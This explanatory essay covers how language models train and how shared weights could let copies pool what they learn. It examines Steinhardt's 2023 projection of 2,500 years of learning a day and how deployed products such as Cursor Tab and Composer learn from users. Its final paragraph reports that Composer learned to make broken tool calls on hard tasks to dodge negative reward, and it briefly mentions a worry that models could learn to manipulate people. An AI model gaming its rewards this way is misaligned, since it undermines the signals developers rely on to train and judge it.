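# Shared learning across copies of an AI model, and the state of continual learning

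## How a language model learns, and when it stops

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. A company trains the network, at great cost, and then runs many copies of it to serve its customers. All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds. In principle, this gives them an advantage over people, because a change to the shared weights would change every copy, while a person who learns something at work has to teach it to colleagues one by one. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, projected in June 2023 that the copies of a 2030 language model could pool their learning in this way and gain 2,500 human-equivalent years of it in a day. The models in general use in December 2026 mostly don't pool their learning. They learn while their developer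 trains them, and the developer normally stops training them before releasing them to customers.

### Weights, tokens and updates

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, with 128,000 to 150,000 entries in the three open models that *Structure Over Scale* (2026) examines. The network combines the input tokens with its weights in many arithmetic steps to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write such a network as one function of the input tokens and the parameters θ, which are the weights. To produce a reply, the system picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

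The weights start out more or less random, and training improves them by small corrections. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and after "is" the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The error score, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.6. It would be zero if the network had given "Paris" a probability of one. Calculus then yields a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and an update moves each weight a short way against its slope:

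new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

A weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Practical methods also rescale the step using a record of past gradients, but the idea is the same. People choose the learning rate used to calculate the weights. According to the course page *Linear regression*, if the rate is too high, the weights bounce around and never settle.

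The slope from a single sentence is erratic, so developers average over many examples, called a batch, before each update. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of an openly published model with 32 billion weights. Each batch held 8 million tokens, or about a thousand passages of 8,192 tokens. The main run covered 5.5 trillion tokens, which at that batch size comes to a little under 700,000 updates. The developers set the learning rate schedule before training began. The rate climbed to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 updates and then fell gradually to about a tenth of that, so text late in the run moved the weights less than text early in the run.

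### Three stages of training

Pretraining uses most of the computation. The network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, academic papers and computer code. Because the text itself contains the right answer, nobody has to label it. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this stage took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips and used 5.5 trillion tokens, which is modest by current standards. *Structure Over Scale* gives about 15 trillion for Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 36 trillion for Qwen 3 8B. The resulting model predicts text well in general but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

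Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of data, often prompts paired with good replies. It starts from a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and uses the same kind of update as the earlier training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), each update covered 524,288 tokens, but the loss counted only the tokens of the replies, so the network was trained to answer the prompts but not to imitate them. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about half a day testing and merging the results. They then added a round of preference tuning, which uses pairs of replies and updates the weights to favour the better reply in each pair.

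Reinforcement learning can train a network without example answers. The network attempts a task, something scores each attempt, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, divides the work between a generator that produces the attempts and a trainer that computes updates from them, and finds that the generator takes most of the time and energy. In each step of an experiment in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the model makes 16 attempts at each of 128 problems, or 2,048 in all. The program then subtracts the average reward for each problem from the reward for each attempt at it. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts count for +0.75 and the wrong ones for −0.25, before a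 final rescaling. If all 16 are right, every difference is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights, which is why the Olmo developers threw out problems that their model already solved too often. The program makes a single update from these results, and the changed network makes the next 2,048 attempts. Such data are called on-policy because they come from the same version of the model that the update changes.

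Something close to Steinhardt's idea already happens inside that step. The 2,048 attempts are independent, so separate copies can make them at the same time, and all the results go into one change to the shared weights. But the developer picks the problems, has a reliable way to score the answers, and decides when to stop.

### After release

When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file and loads it onto servers. From then on, the model generates tokens in response to prompts without changing its weights. Engineers call this inference, which a university lesson page, *How AI Actually Works*, distinguishes from learning.

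Developers openly say that a released model's weights stay fixed. In April 2024, some customers complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same file, and that the file never changed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes a similar policy in 2026, under which each model identifier stands for one fixed set of weights and an improved version gets a new identifier. The software around the model, such as its safety filters, can still change and slightly alter how it behaves, so a difference that a customer notices does not mean the model has learned.

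A developer could compute updates from today's conversations much as it did from the training text, so the reasons for freezing the weights are practical rather than mathematical. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) list the main ones in *Learning on the Job*: the cost of the training equipment, the risk of damaging old skills, and the need to repeat evaluation and safety checks for every update. They work for The Memory Company, whose product stores lessons outside the weights, so they have an interest in emphasizing these drawbacks. Still, the drawbacks are real. Businesses that build on a model also want it to keep behaving as it did when they tested it.

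Learning can resume after a release, but it produces a different model. After Olmo 3 was released, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extra training did not change existing copies of Olmo 3.

### What counts as continual learning

Researchers have worked for decades on systems that keep learning, mostly with networks far smaller than today's language models. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, describe the goal as learning from an endless stream of data, extending what the system has already learned and using it for later learning. The formal version that they study has tasks arriving one after another. After task T, the aim is to keep this sum small:

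loss on task 1 + loss on task 2 + … + loss on task T

Continual learning is hard because the system is still judged on earlier tasks but has little or no access to their data. *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning* (2023) describes a simple test, Split-MNIST, in which a network learns to recognize the ten handwritten digits in five lessons of two digits each. Ordinary gradient updates on each new pair overwrite what the network learned about the earlier pairs, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A good continual learner therefore needs both plasticity, the ability to take in new information, and stability, the ability to keep the old.

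*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) emphasises that continual learning never stops. It treats a learning agent as a search through a set of simpler behaviours, such as all possible settings of a network's weights. After each experience, a rule picks one behaviour from the set. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always acts like the same member of the set. A problem calls for continual learning if none of the best agents for it ever stop learning. The paper gives mastering the board game Go as an example of learning that can end.

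On this account, whether an agent has stopped learning depends on which set we consider. A released chatbot has stopped if the members of the set are settings of the weights. But if they are fixed ways of answering that ignore all past conversations, the same chatbot with a growing file of notes is still moving from one to another, so a system can keep learning while its weights don't change.

Recent work on language models takes that broader view. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) accepts any combination of model and learning mechanism, and measures only whether experience with earlier problems helps with later ones. In one test, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that records some prices in cents and others in dollars. A system that learns should discover the mixed units early and need fewer queries for the later questions. If we keep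 the older requirement of stability, continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences, by any mechanism, while keeping earlier skills. On-the-job learning is continual learning from the work a system does after deployment.

Four related terms are easy to confuse with continual learning. One is online learning, which means changing the weights as data arrive, one example or a few at a time. It usually aims for quick adaptation, and De Lange and colleagues note that it assumes a single task whose data distribution does not change, so forgetting rarely arises. But usage varies, and *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) counts online learning as the special case of continual learning with one example per update.

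In-context learning means using information in the current input to do better, without changing the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the term familiar. In that paper, the input typically held 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, as many as would fit into the context window (the maximum amount of text that a model can take into account at once). Text memory consists of notes, summaries or instructions that a system saves outside the model and puts into later inputs. Retraining means training the model further, or starting again from scratch, and releasing the result as a new version. Developers currently do this when they want new knowledge in the weights.

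| | Where the lesson sits | Which copies get it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | In the current input | The one handling that conversation | At once, until the conversation ends |
| Text memory | In notes outside the model | Those that load the notes | The next time they load them |
| Online learning | In the weights | All that share the updated weights | After an update or a few |
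| Retraining | In the weights of a new version | All copies of the new version | Usually weeks or months |
| Continual learning | Anywhere | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism |

The last row is vague because continual learning is a standard for results, and the other rows describe means of getting them.

### Day-first dates

On Monday, a clerk at a London firm tells its AI assistant that the firm writes dates day-first, so 4/7 means 4 July. On Tuesday, a colleague opens a new conversation and asks for a letter.

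With in-context learning alone, the colleague gets the model's default date format. The lesson still applies if the clerk goes back to Monday's conversation, but it exists nowhere else.

With text memory, who benefits from a lesson depends on who shares the notes. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude has listed everything it remembers on a page where the user can edit or delete any item. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise plans, so in a firm the lesson may well be gone the next day unless somebody has changed the setting. Notes about one user would help the clerk but not the colleague. A common store like the one that Tablan and colleagues tested would help both, because whatever one assistant writes there becomes available to every assistant connected to it, but it would not help a firm across the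 street.

If the developer applied online learning to the weights that all customers share, the firm's lesson could reach everyone by Tuesday, including customers it doesn't suit. One sentence in a small update might not change any reply. But if the update were strong enough to change replies, an office in Chicago that writes dates month-first could start getting letters dated in the London style, unless the training had also tied the habit to the firm's name. The developer could give the firm a private set of weights, but then the lesson would stay inside the firm, as it does with notes.

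If the model learns only through retraining, no copy will have learned Monday's lesson by Tuesday. A new version might have learned it some months later, if the developer trained on Monday's conversation and the conversation had enough effect among trillions of other tokens. The firm would also have to switch to the new version.

The assistant passes the test for continual learning if, on Tuesday, it writes the date in the colleague's letter with the day first and still does everything else as well as it did on Sunday, including dates for Chicago. It doesn't matter whether the lesson is stored in a file or in the weights.

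Most of the world has no use for this firm's date format. But assistants also come across plenty at work that any copy could use, such as a bug in a widely used program or a quicker way to check a proof. All the copies already run on one set of weights, so why doesn't a lesson that one copy learns reach the others?

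## The 2023 projection of 2,500 years of learning in a day

A developer could spread such lessons through the shared weights. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, used ChatGPT to illustrate how this might work. Its copies would talk to millions of users, compute an update from each conversation and send the updates to a central server. The server would average them and apply the result to every copy. Steinhardt called this parallel learning and thought it might be one of models' most important advantages, since it would let them quickly pick up any skill they lacked.

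Steinhardt used the name "GPT2030" for a hypothetical model with the abilities, speed and computing resources he expected of a language model in 2030. He forecast that it would be better than people at some tasks, such as coding, and work about five times as fast as a person, and that its developer could run a great many copies. The projected 2,500 years of learning in a day follow mostly from the number of copies. Steinhardt called the forecast his median bet and said it might be wrong.

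### Hinton's argument

Steinhardt credits the idea to Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize. Hinton was making the same argument publicly at the time. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) gives his abstract for a talk on 25 May 2023, thirteen days before Steinhardt published his forecast.

The talk compared digital and analog hardware for building machines that learn. Digital chips use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but they all carry out exactly the same computation, so the same network can run on any of them. Analog hardware could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of each device, but what a device learns then depends on those quirks and is lost when it breaks. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. A second device can take over the knowledge only by learning to mimic the first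 one's outputs, roughly as a pupil learns from a teacher. Hinton describes this process as slow and painful.

Digital copies of a model can share what they learn without teaching each other. Suppose three copies start with a certain weight at 0.50, and each has a different conversation. The conversations yield changes of +0.02, −0.01 and +0.02, which average +0.01, so all three copies set the weight to 0.51. They do the same for every other weight. This works because each weight has the same role in all three networks. Two people's brains don't have parts that match in this way, so even a perfect record of the changes in one brain would be no use to the other.

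Hinton (2023) described the scale of this sharing in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, an abstract for a talk at MIT, where he wrote of thousands of identical agents looking at thousands of different datasets. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he said that digital copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes.

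Two people would need more than 500 years of talking without a break to exchange a trillion bits, even at the maximum rate speech could carry. Steinhardt puts ordinary speech at 160 words a minute, or about 213 tokens. A token picked from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so speech carries at most about 60 bits a second. In practice it carries much less, because most words are easy to guess from the ones before.

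But a trillion bits of weight changes needn't hold a trillion bits of knowledge. If a copy computes its changes from a conversation of 2,000 tokens, the conversation contains at most 34,000 bits. The copy could send the transcript instead, and the server could compute the same changes from it. So the copies' advantage over people comes less from sending information quickly than from having the new behaviour as soon as they receive new weights. A person who reads a colleague's notes still has to learn from them, and may not.

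The argument changed Hinton's view of AI. In MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, a discussion held later in 2023 by a research centre that studies brains and machines, he described an epiphany he had that spring. While thinking about how to save energy with analog hardware, he realised that digital networks, which people can copy exactly, might be better than brains. He stopped believing, after fifty years, that making AI more like the brain would make it work better.

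Hinton's best evidence comes from training. According to the abstract published by the University of Bristol, large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person partly because copies of a model process different parts of the data and average their weights. Developers do train models in roughly this way, on data they have collected and cleaned beforehand. Steinhardt extended the idea to copies already in use, whose data would be whatever their users typed. Hinton's argument shows that copies can share an update, but not whether a day of customer service would produce a useful one.

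### Two estimates of the number of copies

Steinhardt used two methods to estimate that a developer could have a million copies learning at once. He defined a copy as enough computing power to produce text as fast as a person thinks. He assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, which he converted to 500 tokens. A model running at five times human speed would count as five copies.

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the model needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. By one estimate, the training hardware could therefore have produced about 900 billion tokens with the same number of operations. At 500 tokens a minute, that is about 3,400 years of thinking.

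For 2030, Steinhardt projected a training run of 10²⁸ operations, which is about 33,000 times as many as for GPT-3. The amount of thinking that this could buy grows more slowly, because a larger budget also goes into a larger network, and a larger network costs more to run. He used the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing a training budget between the size of the network and the amount of text. Under that rule, the size grows with the square root of the budget:

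growth in running cost per token = √33,000 ≈ 180

growth in years of thinking = 33,000 ÷ 180 ≈ 180

This raises the total from 3,400 years to about 620,000. By the same rule, GPT-3 was four times too large for the compute used to train it. A model of the right size would need a quarter of the compute to run, which raises the total to about 2.5 million years.

Steinhardt then adjusted the growth factor for departures from the rule. The factor would be lower if developers ran short of good text, and higher if they spent more computation on generating their own training data. He settled on about 100 instead of 180, and estimated 1.8 million years of work. (His rounded factors multiply to about 1.4 million, but the difference matters little here.) He gave even odds that the true figure would lie between 400,000 and 10 million years.

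The last step is to ask how many copies the same chips could run at once. Steinhardt assumed that the training run would take no more than 1.2 years. Chips that can do 1.8 million years of thinking in 1.2 years can run this many copies side by side:

1,800,000 ÷ 1.2 = 1,500,000 copies

A shorter training run would mean that the developer had more chips and could run more copies. With 1.4 million years of work, the number of copies is still above a million. At the bottom of his range, 400,000 years, it is only about 330,000.

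The other estimate starts from the number of users. If a million people are using a model at any given moment, its developer must have enough hardware to run a million copies. ChatGPT had about 13 million active users a day in January 2023. Steinhardt assumed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, and got a total of about 50,000 person-days of text a day, or five to six minutes per user. He thought a future chatbot could plausibly get twenty times as much use, with at least 250 million daily users and a million person-days of text a day. He pointed out that Facebook already had 2 billion daily users.

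The hardware estimate is the number of copies a developer could run if it used all its training chips to run them, while the customer estimate is the number that people would keep busy.

### From copies to years

A million copies running for a day have a million days of experience between them, or 2,740 years, which Steinhardt rounded down to 2,500. He also gave an hourly figure of 114 years. He worried that a model might use that much practice to learn to manipulate people.

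This calculation counts years of learning around the clock. A million copies running all day put in 24 million hours. A person who studied for 2,000 hours a year, a normal working year, would need 12,000 years to match that. So if "human-equivalent years" means years of a career, 2,500 is too low by a factor of almost five.

In a footnote, Steinhardt guessed that GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, could do 125 years of learning a day, and that GPT-3 could do less than 100. The GPT-4 figure matches his customer estimate of 50,000 person-days, which is a twentieth of a million, just as 125 is a twentieth of 2,500. But OpenAI was not updating GPT-4's weights after every conversation. Both the 125 years and the 2,500 years measure how much experience a model's copies have in a day, regardless of whether the model learns anything from it.

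### Five premises

To get from a million days of experience to thousands of years of learning, the argument needs five premises:

1. There are enough copies, about a million at human speed, running on the same weights.
2. Each copy's experience teaches something that the model doesn't already know.
3. The updates from all the copies merge with little loss.
4. Writing the merged updates into the weights spares the model's other skills.
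5. The new weights soon reach every copy.

Steinhardt's two estimates support premise 1. He defended premise 3 briefly, noting that developers already train with batches in the millions and that a measure called the gradient noise scale predicts little waste up to a certain batch size. He based premise 5 on developers' ability to copy improved weights to every server. He said little about premise 2 beyond suggesting that ChatGPT could learn something from each interaction, and his calculation does not account for premise 4.

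The effect of a false premise depends on which one it is. If half of the conversations teach nothing, or half of the information is lost in merging, the projection falls by half and is still enormous. If premise 4 is false, the model could end the day worse than it began, however many copies contributed. If premise 5 is false, the result is mostly delay. A developer that released new weights every three months could still use all of its copies' experience, about 225,000 years per release at Steinhardt's rate. But no copy would benefit the next day, and a lesson about last week's software bug might be out of date by the time it arrived.

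### The number of copies in use

Premise 1 is the easiest to check because companies often announce how much their models are used. One copy generating 500 tokens a minute produces 720,000 a day, so a million copies produce 720 billion.

OpenAI reported that in July 2025 about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending it about 18 billion messages, or 2.6 billion a day. If the average reply was 280 tokens, or about 210 words, ChatGPT was producing 720 billion tokens a day and had reached the million-copy mark. OpenAI didn't give an average length, but 210 words is ordinary for a chatbot's reply. Reasoning models also write many tokens that users never see, which would add to the total. The 700 million weekly users would amount to Steinhardt's 250 million daily users if each used ChatGPT two or three days a week.

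In October 2025, OpenAI said it was processing 6 billion tokens a minute for developers who build on its models, not counting ChatGPT. That same month, Google reported a total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. These totals include text that models read as well as text they write, while Steinhardt's 500 tokens a minute is a speed of thinking. An assistant working on a large program may read many thousands of tokens for every hundred it writes. The last column of the table therefore assumes that models wrote only a tenth of the tokens.

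| | Tokens a day | Copies, counting every token | Copies, counting a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's mark | 720 billion | 1 million | |
| OpenAI's developer service, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| Google's products, October 2025 | 43 trillion | 60 million | 6 million |

Both companies exceed a million copies even in the last column, although OpenAI's developer service would fall short if the share were much below a tenth. But copies can pool updates by simple averaging only if they have the same weights, and each company's total covers several models of different sizes. A single Google model would have to produce about a sixth of the company's output to reach a million copies by itself. ChatGPT may be a better example of many copies with the same weights, since in July 2025 it sent most of its users to a single default model.

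So companies have passed the million-copy mark about five years ahead of the forecast, at least counting all of a company's models together. Some single model has very likely passed it too, because these figures are more than a year old and use has grown since, but the companies don't publish the figures for each model that would confirm this. If premise 1 were the only obstacle, models would already be gaining 2,500 years of learning a day.

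### Are they human-equivalent years?

A commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that the unit is misleading, because the result would not resemble what a person gets from 2,500 years of study. A person who spends years learning looks for things they don't know, follows topics in depth, writes about them, discusses them with other people, and goes back to connect ideas that had seemed unrelated. They also have to decide when to try something new and when to rely on what already works. A chatbot that learns from feedback on its answers does none of this, because it only tries to answer what people ask. People also mostly ask for things they expect it to do well, so their questions tend to miss its gaps. The commenter accepted that a model could gain a large amount of knowledge this way, and might become very capable at some things while staying poor at others.

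I think a simpler problem with the unit is that the years run side by side.

A million copies that start the morning with the same weights each get one day of learning, and they can't build on it until the developer merges the updates. Similarly, if a million people who knew no calculus each studied it for one day, they would put in 2,740 years of study in total, but none of them would know much calculus. Pooling their notes would help, but mostly by correcting mistakes and filling in details of the first lesson. When each step depends on the one before, progress is limited by the number of rounds of learning and merging, and one round a day allows only 365 a year.

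Many of the days would also be near-duplicates, since thousands of people ask for the same cover letter or the same recipe. And measuring this learning in years assumes that a model learns as much from an hour of experience as a person does. Hinton offered some support for this on the panel that MIT CBMM recorded. He argued that a large language model and an MIT undergraduate differ much less than people used to think in how many examples they need to learn the same new task. But he was talking about in-context learning, and parallel learning would have to get similar results by changing the weights.

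Even without the unit, the claim about quantity and breadth is striking. A million copies produce 720 billion tokens a day, enough to match the 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main training run in less than eight days and the 36 trillion behind Qwen 3 8B in 50. The model wrote those tokens, so they measure activity more than new information, but the copies also receive users' questions, files and corrections. Breadth matters most for rare events. If a software fault occurs once in 100,000 working days, one engineer would probably never see it in a career, while a million copies doing similar work would see it about ten times a day. A model that learned from all of them could know the fault well by the end of the week.

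The objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because chatbots then did little except reply. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher on the same panel as Hinton, agreed that machines have an unfair advantage because they can pass on what they learn as batches of parameters, but said that no machine came close to even a "lousy biologist" at thinking through an experiment. Today's AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, do run experiments of a kind, and this is much closer to how people learn on the job than answering one question after another. A coding agent guesses what is causing a bug, changes the program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and it can keep doing this through tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

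Agents can also look for gaps if someone tells them to. A developer can set thousands of them to work on problems that the current model fails about half the time, much as Olmo 3's developers dropped problems that were too easy. But then the developer is choosing what to explore. An agent fixing a bug for a customer stops when the bug is gone, even if another hour of investigation would have taught it why the bug was there, because the customer is paying for the repair.

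The agent has at least run the program, which shows whether the repair worked. A chatbot that suggests a repair may never get that feedback, because satisfied users and users who have given up both tend to close the window without replying.

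## What a deployed copy can learn from its users

That silence is a problem for the second premise, which requires each copy's experience to teach the model something new. The record of a finished conversation is only text, much of which the model wrote. Training the model to predict its own replies would make it more likely to repeat them, including the wrong ones. To improve the model, a developer needs evidence from outside the model about which replies were good.

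Users' messages come from outside the model. A developer could train on them as on any other text, and the model might learn facts that no web page contains. But most messages are requests, which show what the user wanted and not whether they got it.

### Clicks, edits, complaints and hearts

Several kinds of user interaction can provide a training signal. Passing a program's tests is strong evidence that a coding agent's change works, but only for what the tests check. An accepted edit shows that a programmer initially liked the change, and the evidence is stronger if the change is still there a week later. A complaint shows that something went wrong, but often not what would have been right. A click is the easiest signal to collect, but it shows only that something caught a person's interest.

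Ordinary chat produces few such events. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to train on them using live conversations with its AI chatbot. The researchers considered signals including thumbs up or down, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user came back the next day, and chose the Love reaction, a heart that a user can attach to a reply. Hearts were slightly better than thumbs-up at predicting whether a new user would still be active in the second week, but only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one.

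At that rate, it takes 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts. To score replies that nobody reacted to, the Meta team used a reward model, a second network that estimates how likely a reply is to get a heart. They trained it on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from live users.

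So even a very sparse signal can be enough to predict how users will react. But the signal is also uneven, because hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where the user was bonding with the AI. People often used them to end a chat warmly. Hearts probably carry almost no information about whether a tax calculation was right.

### Bits per task

Results are easier to judge in coding and mathematics, but a model learns very little from a single verdict at the end of a long task. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues this in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits for most of the training, when the model can already predict much of the text. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail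 task, the model writes its whole attempt before it gets a single verdict, which provides at most one bit.

Ord estimates that reasoning models were writing more than 10,000 tokens per attempt in training, and that tasks at the frontier in 2025, which took a person an hour or two, would need about a million. If we apply his figures to the 720 billion tokens a day that Steinhardt's million copies would produce, the ceilings are far apart:

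| How the developer uses 720 billion tokens | Most that the signal can convey in a day |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on ordinary text, 3 bits a token | 2.2 trillion bits (270 gigabytes) |
| Pass-or-fail tasks of 10,000 tokens each | 72 million bits (9 megabytes) |
| Pass-or-fail tasks of a million tokens each | 720,000 bits (90 kilobytes) |

Even these ceilings assume that the model passes half the time. If it passes with probability p, the verdict conveys on average

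bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.29 when it is 95%, and 0.011 when it is 0.1%, the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts. If a deployed model succeeds at 95% of its tasks, most of the verdicts only confirm what it already does.

Ord warns against reading too much into these numbers. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less in either kind of training. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit. Some of the bits in pretraining are also nearly useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

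Reinforcement learning works even though it gives a model few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that it can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, with strong gains sometimes visible after ten. The essay's explanation is that those few bits are all relevant, because a pass or a fail concerns only the task. Most of what a network learns from predicting text, by contrast, has no bearing on any particular task, and the resulting corrections drown out the ones that matter.

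As evidence, the essay cites the results of training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. This method gives a correction for every token, so it should easily outperform training on a single reward per attempt if the number of bits in the feedback determined how well a model learned. In practice it does worse. The essay describes its theory as speculative, but this comparison is a good reason not to dismiss user feedback just because it contains little information.

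Ord and the essay agree on the main limitation of reinforcement learning, which they expect to make a model much better at the tasks it trains on but to do little for others. The essay also accepts that the model must already succeed at a task some of the time. A model that always fails gets the same result every time, which by the formula conveys no information. This is a problem for Steinhardt's expectation that parallel learning would supply any skill models lacked, because pass-or-fail rewards can't teach a skill that is missing entirely.

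Learning from users might give a model an ability it almost entirely lacks, and having a million copies would help. Suppose the copies attempt 72 million tasks a day, one task in a hundred is of a certain kind, and the model succeeds at one in 10,000 of those. One copy would probably never succeed, but together the copies would have 72 successes a day to learn from, if something could recognize them as successes.

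Developers can also get more training signal out of each attempt. Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own models for it, describes one way in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Suppose a coding agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and then finishes the task with hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward, so Cursor goes back to the point where it happened, inserts a reminder that lists the available tools, and recomputes the network's probabilities. The reminder makes the wrong tool less likely and the right ones more likely. Cursor then updates the weights so that the network's probabilities without the reminder move closer to those it gave with it.

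This corrects the agent at the exact point where it went wrong. In Cursor's method, the developer creates the reminders, but a user's remark could serve the same purpose. A remark such as "We write dates day-first here" contains much more than one bit of information.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor also runs the closest deployed match to Steinhardt's projection. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles over 400 million requests a day. Because suggestions are short and users respond almost at once, Tab largely avoids the problem of getting a single piece of feedback for a million tokens.

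The company wanted to show fewer bad suggestions, because they distract people. One solution is a separate filter. A programmer who examined GitHub Copilot, a rival product, in 2022 found that it scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor changed the weights of Tab itself instead, using reinforcement learning. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, then showing it earns on average

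0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore earns a positive reward on average when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The average reward is +0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance, where the model does better by showing nothing. A developer who wanted a stricter model could use rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Cursor's actual rewards also depend on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

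The method needs on-policy data, since the update formula holds only for suggestions that the current weights produced. So after each update, Cursor has to deploy the new version and record how users respond to its suggestions. Deploying a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrive evenly through the day, each round draws on 25 to 33 million requests.

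In September 2025, Cursor released a new model for its Tab suggestions. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected over a fifth fewer, which is an improvement for anyone who sees suggestions all day. But the figures fit a model that mainly learned when to show nothing, and they aren't evidence that it learned much about programming.

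### Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is a harder case because it works through whole tasks. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer well but are poor at simulating the person using it. To learn from real users, Cursor added what it calls real-time RL (Jackson, Trapani et al., *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, March 2026).

Each round starts with a checkpoint that is already serving customers. Cursor records how they respond to the checkpoint's work and turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then computes an update to all the weights and tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regression, the new checkpoint replaces the old one. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Users usually respond within an hour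 of a suggested edit, which helps keep the data on-policy or close to it.

In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time, this training improved Composer 1.5 modestly. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If 700 of every 1,000 edits had stayed before, about 716 would stay afterwards. The company reported these figures itself and didn't give margins of error or say how many rounds of training produced them.

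When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, a later model, it gave no newer figures for real-time RL and credited the model's improvement to other things. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an outside account, notes that the reinforcement learning took place in a simulated version of Cursor's own tools. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main phases, further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Live feedback seems to make a small final improvement to a model that learned nearly everything from other training.

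The feedback is also about one kind of work. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor and wants to devote all of the model's capacity to it. That focus makes user behaviour much easier to interpret. If a programmer deletes the agent's code, something was probably wrong with it, whereas someone might stop talking to a general chatbot about their divorce for many reasons.

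Even in this narrow field, Composer learned ways to earn reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first threw out any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. On a task Composer was likely to fail, a valid attempt risked a negative reward, while a broken tool call removed the example from the data. Training therefore favoured broken calls on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

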